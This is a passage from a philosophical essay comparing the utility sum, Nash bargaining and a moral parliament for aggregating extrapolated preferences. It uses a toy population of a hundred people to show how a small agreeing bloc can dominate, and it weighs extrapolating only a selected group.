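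Bargaining with the ninety before they reflect might be like buying a farm from someone who doesn't know there is oil under it. If reflection helps them discover what they had reason to want all along, the comparison is fair and the deal exploits their ignorance. If it gives them new wants that they could just as easily not have acquired, the early deal looks more reasonable, since we don't usually let people out of a contract because their tastes have changed. So the right time to bargain depends partly on the metaethical question of whether there is anything for reflection to discover.

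Under the utility sum, the ninety have the opposite problem. A deal made now would secure everything they currently want, but waiting would leave them with nothing. They might sensibly insist on keeping their 1% whatever happens and postpone deciding about the rest. The others would lose almost nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly recommend giving a small share of resources to views that are easy to satisfy.

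### How six people can outweigh ninety

The six win under the utility sum only because they agree with each other. Their view needn't be wiser or better supported than the others. If no two of the others agreed, a group of two would be enough to decide what happens to the universe.

A defender of the sum can say that this is the right result. Giving the universe to bliss fully satisfies six people, for a total utility of 6. Dividing it equally gives each of the ninety 0.01, each of the six 0.06 and each of the four 0.04, for a total of 1.42. When people want completely different things, dividing resources between them leaves nearly everyone almost entirely unsatisfied.

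But the rule also rewards people for limiting their own reflection. Seven of the ninety could beat the six by joining Ruth's congregation before reflecting and promising never to question its faith. They would be sure to agree, while people who reflected more openly would end up with different views and lose. Agreement also helps under Nash bargaining, since each of the six gets six times the utility of someone who stands alone, but the six can't use their agreement to take anyone else's share.

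Newberry and Ord's parliament can have the same problem as the sum. To avoid the risk of an unpopular option winning by luck, they suggest letting the delegates believe there will be a lottery, but actually choosing the option with the most votes. If everyone has a different linear view, no compromise gives everyone more than they would expect from the lottery, so the delegates may well vote for their own ideals, and the whole universe would then go to bliss with six votes out of a hundred.

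A small bloc's advantage shrinks quickly if other people's views overlap. Suppose each of the ninety thinks the others' ideals are 10% as good as her own, but still sees no value in bliss. A percentage point spent on cathedrals then adds 0.01 to one person's utility and 0.001 to each of the other 89, for a total of 0.099, which is more than the same point spent on bliss would add. An overlap of about 6% would be enough to make cathedrals the better use. But if the ninety valued bliss as much as they valued one another's ideals, spending on bliss would still add more. So whether a small group that converges can dominate everyone else depends on how completely the rest disagree, and on whether their common ground excludes the group's view.

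### Extrapolating only some people

If most people don't want to reflect, as Wei Dai believes, we might extrapolate the preferences of only those who do. Others would exclude some people because of their preferences. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) points out that humanity includes sociopaths and sadists, and that, judging by our moral record, an AI that followed human preferences could just as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. A small group would also be easier to study closely, and if its members were similar, they would have fewer conflicts to resolve.

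If we count only the ten in our population, the ninety get nothing. The ten keep an extra 1% of the universe, and the ninety lose their whole lives. A supporter of selection could answer that the ten would look after the ninety, because thoughtful people care about others. Some thoughtful people would, but the six want as many blissful minds as possible, and the resources needed to support ninety ordinary human beings could produce more bliss in other minds.

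It is also hard to find a good test for choosing the group. Selecting for intelligence makes little sense, because an idealising procedure already asks what people would want if they were smarter. This counts against choosing Nobel laureates in the sciences, who are famous for their intelligence and respected in most countries. A science prize is also a poor test of good character. And if we select people for their moral views, we have decided which views are best before extrapolating anyone.

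A small group may leave out the view that most deserves to be heard. Moorhouse and MacAskill make this point about concentrated power in general, since people can only trade on behalf of a moral view if at least one of them holds it. Choosing the group by lottery would be fairer than choosing it by merit, but a small sample could still leave that view out. If we drew ten of our hundred people at random, there would be a 65% chance of missing all of the four and a 52% chance of missing all of the six. For the real population, a sample of many thousands would solve most of this problem and still be much easier than extrapolating everyone's preferences.

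We can ignore some of the sadists' preferences without ignoring the sadists altogether. Harsanyi, who wanted to count everyone equally, would have left out preferences based on sadism or envy. A sadist's wish for others to suffer would then not count, but his preferences about his own food, health and friendships still would. This also requires a moral judgement about which preferences to leave out. But if we wrongly exclude a preference, the person still has a say in everything else.

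Selecting a group doesn't remove the need for an aggregation rule either. Once the ninety are excluded, the utility sum gives the whole universe to bliss, while Nash bargaining gives 60% to bliss and 40% to wisdom. The six who favor bliss would have good reason to prefer the sum, and the four who favor wisdom to prefer Nash bargaining, even though all ten have reflected as much as anyone could ask.
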